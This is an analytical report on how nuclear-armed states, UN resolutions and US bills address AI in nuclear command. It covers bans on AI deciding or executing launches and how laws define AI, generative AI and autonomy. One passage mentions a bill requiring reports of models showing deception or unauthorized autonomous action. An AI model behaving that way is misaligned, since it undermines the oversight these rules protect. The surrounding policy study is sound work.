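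India's delegate said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the automatic transcript published as UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). But he also said that AI could improve nuclear command systems, that some of the concepts lacked a common understanding, and that "a technology as a whole should not be stigmatized". This last point is the closest any nuclear-armed state came to asking for a narrower category. A rule limited to generative AI would stigmatize less of the technology, but it would not address India's complaint about unclear concepts.

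Pakistan had nearly the opposite complaint about breadth. According to RSIS's summary, Pakistan said the resolution missed risks that AI poses to nuclear stability outside command systems and ignored differences in how nuclear states run those systems and how much they disclose. In the same summary, China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear powers. Reaching Critical Will lists no explanation from Israel or North Korea.

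Some supporters had reservations too. Australia voted in favor but would have liked more on AI's opportunities. Egypt, another supporter, regretted that the sponsors had made the draft much less ambitious in order to win over nuclear-armed states, which had rejected it anyway.

### Russia's objection to undefined terms

Russia gave the most far-reaching reason. Its delegate told the First Committee that states did not agree on what the basic terms meant, including human control and "the definition of artificial intelligence itself". He said any commitment would be speculative and open to varied interpretations until they did (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). He also argued that the nuclear uses of AI belong within wider talks on strategic stability, held primarily among the states that have nuclear weapons.

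Russia had set out the argument about terms at greater length in its own reply to resolution 79/239. There it called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint", described several ways to exercise it, and said that the human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force. But it opposed putting four sets of terms into international agreements, on the grounds that international law does not clearly define them:

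- "meaningful human control"
- "forms and degree of human involvement"
- "context-appropriate human control and judgement"
- "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability"

Russia probably sent this reply in 2025, although the Arms Control Association dates it to December 2024. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office, the Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December, so Russia would have had only a week to reply that year. The Association's date is more likely that of the resolution.

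In its later report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, Russia promises a decisive role for "human involvement and judgment", a phrase hardly more precise than the terms it rejects. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because Russia objects to vague terms in agreements, where other governments could hold it to their own interpretation. In a national report, Russia is the only interpreter. This suggests that Russia is at least partly concerned about who interprets the words.

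By Russia's standard, a rule on generative AI would be harder to negotiate than a technology-neutral one. Negotiators would have to agree on what AI is, which AI is generative, and what humans must do. A technology-neutral rule requires agreement only on the last of these, which Russia also considers undefined. "Generative AI" is a technical term that engineers could arguably define more easily than "meaningful", but the definition would have to hold for as long as the agreement did, and developers keep changing what the models do.

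States can also agree without defining their terms, as China and the United States did in Lima. That worked for a single sentence with no means of enforcement, but a ban on a class of equipment would be harder to agree on without definitions, because every government would want to know whether the ban covered its own systems.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons give some idea of the pace to expect. They ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, after Russian opposition had weakened the text, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the United States also opposed stronger terms and that the agreement leaves open whether any rules will be binding. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports a binding treaty on such weapons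 "when the conditions are mature". With these three governments involved, a quick agreement on the meaning of generative AI seems unlikely.

### Generative AI and "hallucinations"

The national statements quoted here, the Seoul blueprint's nuclear sentence and the General Assembly's resolution do not name generative AI, language models or foundation models. But the resolution uses one word that people associate with them. In the sixth paragraph of the preamble, the Assembly warns that the technical limitations of AI systems "could produce hallucinations", along with other flawed or misleading outputs, and that these could lead to accidental nuclear use. A hallucination here is a fabricated statement that a model outputs as fact, and the term became common as a description of chatbots' errors.

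The paragraph still doesn't separate generative AI from other AI. It attributes these outputs to malfunction, exploitation and intrusion, which can affect any computer, and to biases in training data and algorithm design, which can affect even a model that only sorts radar returns. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on this paragraph, partly because it seemed to conflate general digital risks with weaknesses specific to AI. The Assembly kept the paragraph by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions. The whole resolution received 14 more votes in favor. The operative paragraphs contain no measure aimed at hallucinations.

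## What do US bills and statutes forbid, and which machines do they name?

The main American bills and laws on nuclear launch cover AI in general, autonomous weapons or automation, and none has a separate rule for generative AI. Only one has been enacted, a 2024 statement of policy that forbids nothing outright. Two Senate bills from 2026 would bar AI from executing a nuclear launch, while the Senate's version of the annual defense bill would bar AI and "autonomy" from the decision to launch. That defense bill still appeared unfinished in mid-November 2026.

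### The 2023 bill

Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues introduced S.1394, the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, in the U.S. Senate on 1 May 2023. Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck sponsored the House version, H.R.2894. Buck was a Republican, so the proposal had some support from both parties.

The section of the bill that contains the ban does not use the words "artificial intelligence". It would deny federal money for using an "autonomous weapons system that is not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for such a launch. AI appears only in the title, the findings and the "sense of Congress", a formal, non-binding statement of opinion in which the sponsors wrote that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. In the findings, they quoted the Nuclear Posture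 Review's promise of a human in the loop and the nuclear sentence from the February 2023 declaration on military AI, but they used neither wording in the ban.

The bill takes its definition of an autonomous weapons system from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Such a system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition does not depend on the type of software, so a system could meet it whether it runs on hand-written rules or a neural network. A language model that drafts options for the President would not meet it, because the model is not a weapon system.

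The sponsors defined meaningful human control as human control of the selection and engagement of targets, and of the time, location and manner of use. This is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapons system, which picks its own targets once someone has switched it on. If a person controls which targets the system picks and attacks, it is hard to see how it is operating autonomously. On a strict reading, no system acting autonomously could be under meaningful human control, so the ban would cover all of them and the words about human control would add nothing.

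The words "meaningful human control" do have some effect if they refer to how people are using a system at a given moment. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the system *can* do, so it includes a weapon whose crew has left its autonomous mode off. If a person chooses each of that weapon's targets, it is under meaningful human control. This reading seems the most sensible, since it bans autonomous launches without banning every launcher capable of them.

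A government could also read the bill much more loosely. A commander who sets the targets, time and manner of use before switching a system on has, in a sense, already controlled everything on the list. A leader could then activate something like Perimeter and claim to have exercised meaningful human control. The sponsors surely did not intend this, but the bill does not specify when humans must exercise that control.

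There may be a bigger gap in the phrase "select and engage". Military planners choose many nuclear targets long before a war, so an automatic system that fired missiles at those targets would choose when to launch but not what to hit. The Pentagon has a separate category, semi-autonomous weapon systems, for weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's 2026 bill follows the Pentagon's definition of that category and allows the machine to control the "timing of when to fire", among other functions. A government lawyer could therefore argue that a doomsday machine with preset targets is only semi-autonomous and that the 2023 ban does not cover it. A court might well reject that argument because it so plainly defeats the ban's purpose, but a simple ban on launching without a human order would not have left room for it.

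The bill would also have cut off money only for using such a system, so the Pentagon could still have designed and built one. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### The policy statement that became law

In December 2024, five weeks after the Lima statement, Congress did pass a weaker text, section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025, the annual law that sets defense policy. The section makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. Congress mentioned the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle that executing the President's decisions requires "positive human actions".

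Section 1638 covers AI in general and does not treat generative AI separately. It is a statement of policy, so it does not ban any particular use, limit spending or set a penalty. The Pentagon could put AI into any part of nuclear command and comply, provided the safeguards still worked. Members of Congress can use the statement to question officials about a new system, but they would have trouble using it to stop one.

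Still, the phrase "positive human actions" is more exact than most of the international promises. It means a person must do something, such as turn a key, before the President's order takes effect. A system that fires unless an officer stops it would not meet this standard, but it might meet a promise of human "involvement" or "oversight". The reference to validating messages would also apply to a model that checks whether an Emergency Action Message is authentic, a step most of the other texts do not mention.

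The three safeguards concern the weapons, the orders and the execution of the President's decision, but not warning or advice. A machine-learning program that wrongly reported an attack might not affect any of the listed safeguards, even if the President launched because of it. The term "nuclear safeguards" could perhaps be stretched to include checks on a warning, but the examples suggest it means protecting the order after the President has given it.

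The fiscal 2026 act has more provisions on AI, but they seem to concern other matters. LawAI, a legal research institute, highlights five, and judging by their titles, none is about nuclear launch. They include a steering committee on the future of AI, security requirements for AI systems that the Pentagon buys, and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons.

### Bans on execution

Senators returned to the subject in 2026, this time with bans. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), an article for the Arms Control Association's magazine, Liang attributes their interest to growing unease over the Trump administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy. In January, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had ordered a new policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over such terms followed. If vendors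 cannot set their own limits, legal limits from Congress matter more.

U.S. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced S.4113, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, on 17 March. It would prohibit the Department of Defense from using AI "for the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". But the bill opens with a statement that the United States must "aggressively adopt" military AI.

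The bill's nuclear ban has no exceptions, even for a machine that errs less often than a launch crew. The Secretary of Defense can waive the bill's separate ban on lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment, for up to a year at a time. To do so, the Secretary must certify that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver and that the system errs no more often than trained people doing the same work.

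The word "execution" narrows the ban. In nuclear policy, people usually distinguish executing a decision from making it, as France, the United Kingdom and the United States did in 2022. If Slotkin's nuclear clause uses the word this way, it would not prevent a model from deciding to launch if people or simpler machines carried out the order. Her separate rule on autonomous weapons might prevent this, but only if the model counted as part of such a weapon, and the Secretary could waive that rule.

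The word "execution" could also ban some uses of AI that leave the launch decision to the President. Suppose an attack has destroyed several radio links and a machine-learning program picks the best surviving route for a launch order. The program helps to execute the launch, so the clause would arguably ban it, even though the President made the decision and every crew still has to act on the order. "Detonating" could raise a similar question about the software in a warhead's fuze, if the definition of AI were broad enough to include it. Slotkin may have wanted people at every stage after the decision, but her bill doesn't define how far "execution" extends.

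Senator Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S.4656) on 2 June. It repeats Slotkin's ban almost word for word and adds one on using AI "for the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon". The added ban would cover work that staff do in peacetime. A planner who asked a language model to rank possible targets would at least come close to breaking it, even if a general approved the final list.

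But elsewhere in the bill, Gillibrand lists the same banned uses among those that officials may approve. Section 3 creates a category of "high-consequence" AI applications, the first of which is AI that selects targets for a nuclear weapon or executes its launch or detonation. A senior official, ranked no lower than an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, can approve deployment of anything in the category after testing, legal review and other checks. The Pentagon must normally notify Congress 15 days before the first deployment, but in extraordinary circumstances it may do so up to 48 hours afterward. Under Section 6, however, the Department "may not" use AI for these nuclear purposes.

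The ban should prevail, because section 3 sets conditions that an application must meet before deployment, and meeting them does not make an otherwise illegal application legal. Gillibrand may have kept the checks as a fallback in case a later Congress repealed the ban, or her staff may have combined two drafts. A Pentagon lawyer could still argue that Congress would not have created an approval process for something it had forbidden entirely. Removing the nuclear entry from section 3, or adding a line saying that approval does not override section 6, would rule out that argument.

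The category of high-consequence applications could still cover nuclear systems that the bill does not ban. Its definition mentions "any use relating to nuclear command, control, and communications" and decision support in time-sensitive operations, although the Secretary would have to designate most such uses for them to count. A model that assesses missile warnings could then be legal but need high-level approval, a named human decision-maker and a way to switch it off. Section 4 would also make it Pentagon policy that AI can support analysis and recommendations but cannot substitute for accountable human judgment in decisions to use force. This policy would rule out letting a model make the launch decision, which the ban on "execution" might miss.

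Unlike the 2023 bill, Gillibrand's would also stop the Pentagon from developing or buying most autonomous weapon systems, whether or not they use AI. This part of the bill exempts semi-autonomous weapons that meet certain conditions, so it might not cover a rule-based launcher that fired at preset targets, for the same reason that Markey's bill might not.

### The ban on decisions in the Senate defense bill

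On 8 June, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, senior Democrats on defense spending and defense policy, introduced the bill with the best prospects, which covers autonomous weapons and military AI. According to Liang, the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted it into the draft defense bill for fiscal 2027, along with substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee finished the draft on 10 June and reported it on 15 June as *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

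Section 1647 would add a permanent section to US law on the armed forces. Under one subsection, the Secretary of Defense "may not use autonomy or an artificial intelligence capability" for three purposes unless another statute allows it. The first is "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The others are certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and the use of lethal force by autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment".

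The qualifier about human judgment applies only to the rule on lethal force. The ban for nuclear weapons has no such qualifier, so the Pentagon could not satisfy it by showing that an officer had supervised the machine. The Secretary cannot waive the ban, and only Congress could make an exception, by passing another law.

The ban also covers machines that do not use AI. The bill defines "autonomy" as a capability that lets a particular action of a system be "automatic", or lets it govern itself within set limits with minimal human oversight. A chain of if-then rules can make an action automatic. An American version of the fully automatic launch system that Korobushin described would therefore violate the ban, even if all its code dated from the 1980s. A semi-automatic version probably would not, because the machine would only pass the final choice to officers in a bunker.

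The meaning of using a machine "for" a decision is less clear. Most readers would take the clause to ban a machine from making the decision, but in ordinary English, a president who reads a model's assessment before ordering a launch has also used AI for that decision. This wider reading would ban much of the decision support that Strategic Command wants. It also fits poorly with the rest of the section, which opens with a policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities". The narrower reading is therefore more likely, but the wording "to make the decision" would have removed the doubt.

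Under the narrower reading, AI-generated advice would be covered only by other safeguards, such as testing. The bill would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to run tests under realistic conditions of autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. Liang points out that the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

Two later subsections could weaken the nuclear ban. The first, subsection (j), limits the section's requirements to lethal autonomous weapon systems and to AI capabilities that support certain steps in lethal targeting, such as the "decision to engage" a target. A computer that ordered nuclear launches might not count as a lethal autonomous weapon system, because it would belong to a command network and might not select targets. It also would not clearly support a "decision to engage", which the bill defines as a determination by a human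 official. Read literally, subsection (j) may not cover AI that replaces the official, although it covers AI that advises the official. Rule-based software would be even less likely to be covered, because the targeting category includes only AI.

This literal reading is probably wrong. The section distinguishes between a "policy", "requirements" and "prohibitions", and subsection (j) refers only to requirements. The section also exempts some systems, such as mines and unarmed platforms, from the policy and the requirements but not from the prohibitions. Moreover, the ban on domestic surveillance would mean almost nothing if it covered only lethal targeting, because surveillance of people in the United States is rarely part of a lethal strike. Even so, Congress should not leave the scope of a nuclear ban to inference.

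Subsection (k) is harder to dismiss, because it provides that nothing in the section prevents "the lawful use of military capabilities", or the rapid development and deployment of systems that rely on AI in a crisis, conflict or war. Any nuclear launch would almost certainly happen in one of those situations. The word "lawful" offers some protection, because a use that the section prohibits is not lawful, but the part about rapid deployment does not repeat the word. A secretary who wanted to install an AI launch system during a war could cite that part, although using the system to decide on a launch would still seem to be illegal. The drafters also described the section as "temporary in nature", to last until the technology needs less direct oversight, but they set no end date.

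Section 1653 of the bill is closer to technology-neutral wording. It would require the Secretary to issue rules under which every decision to approve, start or stop using force is "attributable to human commanders and operators". Using any weapon system, autonomous or not, must not eliminate human responsibility. The rules would cover a decision to stop a nuclear war as well as to start one, whereas the nuclear ban covers only starting one. But "attributable", like "responsibility" in China's white paper, requires less than control. The section partly addresses this by requiring exercises that test people for automation bias and for their ability to question or override a system.

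### Decision or execution?

The nuclear rule in S.4784 bans AI from deciding to launch, while the nuclear rules in Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bills ban it from executing a launch. If a model decided to launch and officers sent out its order, this would break the rule in S.4784. It would not clearly break the other two, although it would go against Gillibrand's policy on human judgment. If the President decided to launch and an AI program converted the order into commands for each missile, this would break Slotkin's and Gillibrand's bans but not the one in S.4784.

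A single model that detected an attack, ordered a response and sent the launch commands would violate all three bans. Most people probably imagine such a model when they talk about AI launching nuclear weapons, so the sponsors may have thought the difference in wording was unimportant. The difference matters more for systems that engineers might actually propose, which would take over one step at a time.

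A ban on decisions, rather than on execution, protects what the international promises have most in common. It covers roughly the same step as the Lima statement and allows software that makes communications more reliable. A ban on execution would keep a human check between the order and the weapon, which could be valuable if someone sent a false order or a machine made the decision despite the rules. Congress could have both protections by banning AI from making the decision and requiring a human act before the order takes effect, as section 1638 already recommends.

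In the faulty warning of June 1980, a chip sent false numbers to the people who would have advised the President. Neither kind of ban covers this failure, because the chip didn't make a decision or carry out a launch. The 2022 promise of human control extends to actions critical to "informing" a decision, but Slotkin's nuclear ban and the one in S.4784 do not.

Liang treats the Senate committee's clause as the ban that Markey, Lieu and their colleagues sought in 2023. That describes the aim fairly, but the texts are quite different. The 2023 bill covered target selection, as Gillibrand's does, while S.4784 has no specific ban on AI in nuclear targeting. However, S.4784's prohibitions do not depend on whether a launch computer counts as a weapon system that selects its own targets, at least if subsection (j) does not alter them.

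### The House bill and the rewrite of Directive 3000.09

The House Armed Services Committee approved the House version of the defense bill, H.R.8800, late on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). A subcommittee draft published by the committee includes a section titled "Update of Policy on Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems". Liang reports that the House bill would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the issues in the Senate bill, but would leave more of the detail to the Pentagon. In Liang's comparison, the ban on nuclear launch decisions appears only in the Senate bill.

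The next day, President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI that, among other measures, ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. The order could change the meaning of any law that borrows its terms from the directive, though it does not by itself change who may launch a nuclear weapon.

A Pentagon rewrite of its directive on autonomous weapons would affect some of these bills more than others. Markey's bill would have used the directive's definition as it stood on the day the bill became law. If Congress had passed the bill after a rewrite, the new definition would have decided which machines the nuclear ban covered, but later rewrites would have had no effect. Slotkin's nuclear ban does not use the directive, and her provisions on conventional autonomous weapons cite the edition of 25 January 2023. Section 1647 of S.4784 has its own definition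 of an autonomous weapon system, so the Pentagon could not narrow it by rewriting the directive. But section 1653 requires weapons to comply with the directive "or any successor directive", so a rewrite would change the standards they have to meet.

This is a practical reason to put definitions in the law itself, especially when the department that the law restrains also writes the directive. But a definition in a statute is slow to change, and an outdated one could miss new kinds of machine. A ban that covers anything "automatic" is less likely to miss them than one that lists current technologies.

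### What happened to the fiscal 2027 bill

The defense bill soon met opposition over other matters. The legislative news service Legis1 reports that a procedural vote on H.R.8800 failed in the House in late June. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026) shows that senators voted 50 to 46 on 14 July to begin debate on S.4784, short of the three-fifths majority they needed. Democrats blocked the bill mainly to protest Trump's war in Iran and the size of the defense budget, according to NOTUS's *Senate Democrats Filibuster Defense Bill to Protest Iran War and Budget Hike*. These reports do not mention the nuclear clause as a cause, which is unsurprising because a Republican majority had accepted its wording from Democrats.

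The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. But as Lee reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026), House Republicans arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a contentious voter identification bill, before sending the package to the Senate. Senate Republican leaders had said they lacked the votes to pass it. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that act.

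Work on the defense policy bill continued into the autumn. On 6 October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), addressed to the leaders of both armed services committees. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the separate spending bill, Republican staff still used the policy bill's Senate number, S.4784, which suggests that Congress had not yet agreed on a final act. The summary is undated, but the committee's draft of the spending bill (2026) is dated 15 November.

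Congress often completes the defense bill in December, after negotiators merge the House and Senate versions. The negotiators could keep the Senate's nuclear clause, rewrite it or replace it with the House's instruction to update the directive. If they replace it, the policy statement in section 1638 will remain the main US statute on the subject.

### Where generative AI fits

| Text | Forbidden act | Machine named | Exceptions or limits | Status |
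|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.1394 / H.R.2894 (2023) | Spending money to launch a nuclear weapon, or select or engage its targets, with such a system | Autonomous weapons system | Systems under "meaningful human control" | Lapsed |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 act | None; AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards | AI | Statement of policy only | Law since December 2024 |
| S.4113, Slotkin (2026) | Executing a launch or detonation | AI | None; the waiver covers only autonomous weapons | Introduced in March |
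| S.4656, Gillibrand (2026) | Selecting nuclear targets; executing a launch or detonation | AI | None stated, but the same uses appear on a list for approval | Introduced in June |
| S.4784, section 1647 (2026) | The decision to initiate a launch or detonation | Autonomy or AI | Other statutes; unclear effect of subsections (j) and (k) | Blocked in the Senate in July; apparently unfinished in mid-November |

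The three 2026 bans would apply to generative AI because they cover AI in general. All three take their definition of AI from the same 2020 law, as does S.4697, another bill introduced in the U.S. Congress this year. The nuclear clauses do not distinguish between a language model and a program that sorts radar returns.

The sponsors could have distinguished between kinds of AI, because they used narrower categories for other purposes. Gillibrand's bill uses the broad term "artificial intelligence" in its nuclear weapons ban, but it also defines a "frontier artificial intelligence model" as a general-purpose, foundation or other large-scale model that the Secretary designates as significant for national security. The bill uses this narrower term only to decide which contractors would have to report security incidents, such as stolen model weights, and worrying behavior by their models, such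 as deception or unauthorized autonomous action.

S.4784 has a similar pattern. It includes sections on the Pentagon's generative AI platform, a definition of "foundation model" for purchasing rules, and a requirement that AI products cite sources when they generate or summarize text. Liang describes the bill as largely supportive of the Pentagon's plans to expand its use of generative AI. S.4784 is weaker evidence of a deliberate choice than Gillibrand's bill, because different people wrote different parts of this enormous defense bill, and the staff who drafted the nuclear clause may never have considered the wording of the purchasing rules.

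Both bills nonetheless show where legislators have found a narrower category useful. A rule on reporting stolen model weights makes sense only for systems that have weights, and a rule on citing sources only for those that produce information. A ban on letting a machine make the launch decision makes equal sense for a language model, a radar classifier and a relay circuit, and S.4784 came closest to covering all three.

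## How do existing laws and policies define AI, generative AI and ordinary software?

The 2026 Senate bills borrow a definition of AI that does not require a machine to learn, so it can cover a missile's guidance computer as well as a neural network. The European Union's definition excludes simple rule-based software. Definitions of generative AI exclude nearly all older software, along with many machine-learning programs that could be just as dangerous in a nuclear system. The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons by what they do, which excludes software that only gives advice. The clearest distinction between classical software and software trained on data is in an Air Force safety manual, which does not mention AI.

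### Three ordinary programs

Programs that militaries have used for decades help show what each definition covers. One is a fixed alarm threshold, such as a rule that raises an alarm when a satellite measures more infrared light than a set limit. Another is the program in a missile guidance computer, which adds up measured accelerations to work out the missile's speed and position, steers it toward the planned path and shuts off the engine at the right moment.

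The third is a radar tracking filter, which is harder to classify. It predicts where an object should be, compares the prediction with the next radar reading, and settles on a point in between:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

Suppose the filter predicts that a missile is 100 km away and the radar measures 104 km. If the filter gives the prediction three times as much weight as the measurement, K is 0.25 and the new estimate is 101 km. In a Kalman filter, the common version, K can change with each reading as the filter's estimate becomes more or less certain. The filter makes predictions and adjusts to data, but engineers wrote the formula for every adjustment.

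### The definition in the Senate bills

Section 9401 of title 15 of the U.S. Code (2024) defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for human-defined objectives, make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". Under the full definition, reproduced in a Saint Louis University library guide, these systems use machine and human inputs to perceive environments, abstract those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and use "model inference to formulate options for information or action".

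Read on its own, the first sentence covers all three programs, because the threshold decides whether to sound an alarm, the guidance computer decides when to shut off the engine, and the filter predicts where a missile will be.

The rest of the definition narrows this if a machine must have every listed feature. The threshold would then fall outside the definition, since comparing a reading with a limit does not build a model of anything. The guidance computer would probably still qualify, because it estimates its own position from sensor readings and uses the estimate to choose a steering command. The filter would almost certainly qualify, because its whole purpose is to model an object's motion. Congress did not write "trained", and statisticians used both "model" and "inference" long before machine learning became common, though an engineer might object that "model inference" now usually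 means running a trained model.

It is also unclear whether the list of features is a test. Congress used the first sentence to define what AI "means", and the second sentence, which contains the list, only describes what AI systems do.

The definition's origin helps explain its breadth. Its first sentence is nearly identical to an earlier definition by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, which Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces from a recommendation on AI policy. Congress put the definition into a 2020 law on AI research. A broad definition does little harm in that law, since at worst an agency counts an old program in a research plan, but in a ban it would determine what is illegal.

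The OECD revised its definition in 2023. Under the new wording, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs, which can include "content". This makes the definition fit generative AI better. Section 9401 still has the older wording, but that probably doesn't exempt language models, because a model that drafts options for a president is making recommendations.

### The list in the fiscal 2019 defense act

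In section 238(g) of the defense act for fiscal 2019, Congress took a different approach and listed five things that AI includes. Any one of them is enough:

1. A system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that can learn from experience.
2. A system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action.
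3. A system designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks.
4. A set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task.
5. A system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that achieves goals by perceiving, planning, learning and acting.

The first four reappear almost word for word in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan on regulating advanced AI.

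The list mentions learning several times, but a system can qualify without it. A guidance computer arguably meets the first description because it corrects for unpredictable winds and variations in engine thrust without anyone overseeing it in flight. The filter comes close to the second description because it does work that radar operators once did by hand. The threshold is the weakest candidate, though a lawyer could argue that noticing a missile launch requires human-like perception.

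The first description partly defines AI by a lack of human oversight, regardless of how the software works. This has some merit for a nuclear rule, because a fully automatic version of Perimeter would count as AI even if its code were a chain of if-then tests. But a version with one officer nominally in charge might not count, depending on how much oversight is "significant".

The House draft also defines learned software much more clearly. It defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a set of values or weights that a machine learning process has calculated from training data and that turn input data into predictions. Whether software meets this definition depends on where its values came from. A limit would be covered if a learning program had fitted it to records of past launches, but not if an engineer had chosen it. Engineers sometimes tune tracking filters on recorded data too, so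 people could still argue about what counts as machine learning, but far less than under section 9401.

### A broad definition in a ban on launching

U.S. Senator Slotkin's bill would ban using AI, as defined in section 9401, to execute a nuclear launch or detonation. Software has long done much of the work of launching and detonating nuclear weapons, including sending the final launch signal, steering the missile and triggering the warhead's fuze.

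The fuze closely fits the first sentence of section 9401. People set its objective, such as a burst at a certain height, and it then decides when it has reached that height. On this reading, the bill would outlaw ordinary working parts of American missiles, with no possibility of a waiver.

Slotkin clearly did not intend this, and a court would look hard for another reading. A more realistic problem is that the case might never reach a court, leaving the Pentagon's own lawyers to decide which software the ban covers. To keep existing missiles legal, they would need a narrower definition of AI than the one Congress wrote. They might limit it to machine learning, or to software that chooses among several options. They could then apply the definition they adopted for old fuzes to a new system that Congress did mean to ban. An over-broad definition can therefore leave a department with more discretion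 than a precise one.

The Senate defense bill has a milder form of the same problem. Read literally, its ban on using AI or autonomy for "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation" could cover a fuze, which determines when a detonation starts. The clause more naturally refers to the decision to use the weapon, which comes much earlier, but deleting "or detonation" or exempting fuzes would remove the ambiguity.

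### Europe's exclusion of simple rules

The definition in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 follows the revised OECD wording and also depends on whether a system "infers" how to generate its outputs. According to the preamble, the definition should not cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". European Commission guidance from February 2025 also excludes basic data processing, classical heuristics and simple prediction.

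The alarm threshold plainly falls outside the definition. The guidance computer probably does too, since its designers wrote its equations. The tracking filter is a closer case because it infers where an object is. But it does not infer *how* to work that out, because its designers specified the method.

This would solve the problem of the fuze, but a ban that used the European definition would also exempt if-then launch systems, including the fully automatic one that Korobushin described. The exclusion also does not cover all hand-written software. The Commission counts expert systems as AI if they reason from encoded knowledge, so drafters would have to distinguish reasoning with rules from merely executing them.

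American legislators could borrow only the EU AI Act's wording, because the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Drafters therefore cannot expect European regulators to rule on whether it covers a nuclear command system.

### Generative and general-purpose models

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined generative AI as AI models that "emulate the structure and characteristics of input data" to generate synthetic content, including images, video, audio, text and other digital content. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but someone drafting a pledge could still copy the definition.

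None of the three ordinary programs fits this definition. A neural network that reads radar tracks and outputs "launch" or "do not launch" probably does not fit it either. Its designers would have trained it on data, but it would not imitate that data to create content. A ban limited to generative AI in this sense would therefore permit such a network, which is one of the machines that people most fear.

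Under the EU's AI Act, a "general-purpose AI model" is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many other systems. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, and so needs stricter rules, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The Commission's guidance from July 2025 makes generative ability part of the practical test for whether a model is general-purpose at all. It suggests counting a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

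The House draft defines a foundation model in the usual way but also requires that developers designed the model for "generality of output". It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning. The draft does not define generative AI separately.

Regulators like computing thresholds because developers can measure how much computing they use, but that is the wrong measure of danger in nuclear command. Training a small network only on radar tracks might take a tiny fraction of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, yet the network could do as much damage as the largest language model if it had authority to launch.

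### Weapons that act and software that advises

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), avoids this difficulty because its test for an autonomous weapon does not depend on the type of software. Its glossary defines neither AI nor generative AI, even though several of its rules apply to "AI capabilities".

A nuclear missile's guidance computer would normally belong to a semi-autonomous system at most, because people have already chosen the target. If the tracking filter is installed in an interceptor missile, it is part of a weapon system, which may or may not be autonomous. The directive does not apply to the same filter in a warning radar, or to the alarm threshold, because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems".

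A language model that reads warning data and advises the President to launch does not fire weapons itself, so it needs neither the senior approval that the directive requires for many autonomous weapons nor a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment". Liang points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

The Pentagon's dictionary includes related equipment in its definition of "weapon system", so a lawyer could argue that the model is part of the weapon system it serves. But by the same argument, the warning radars and radio links would also be part of a weapon system, and the exclusion would cover very little.

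Some analysts want to change the Pentagon's definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would cover a model with the power to decide, but it might not cover one that only makes recommendations for a person to approve, even if the person always approves them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* calls for a more modest update. According to CSIS, Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and required yearly reviews after that.

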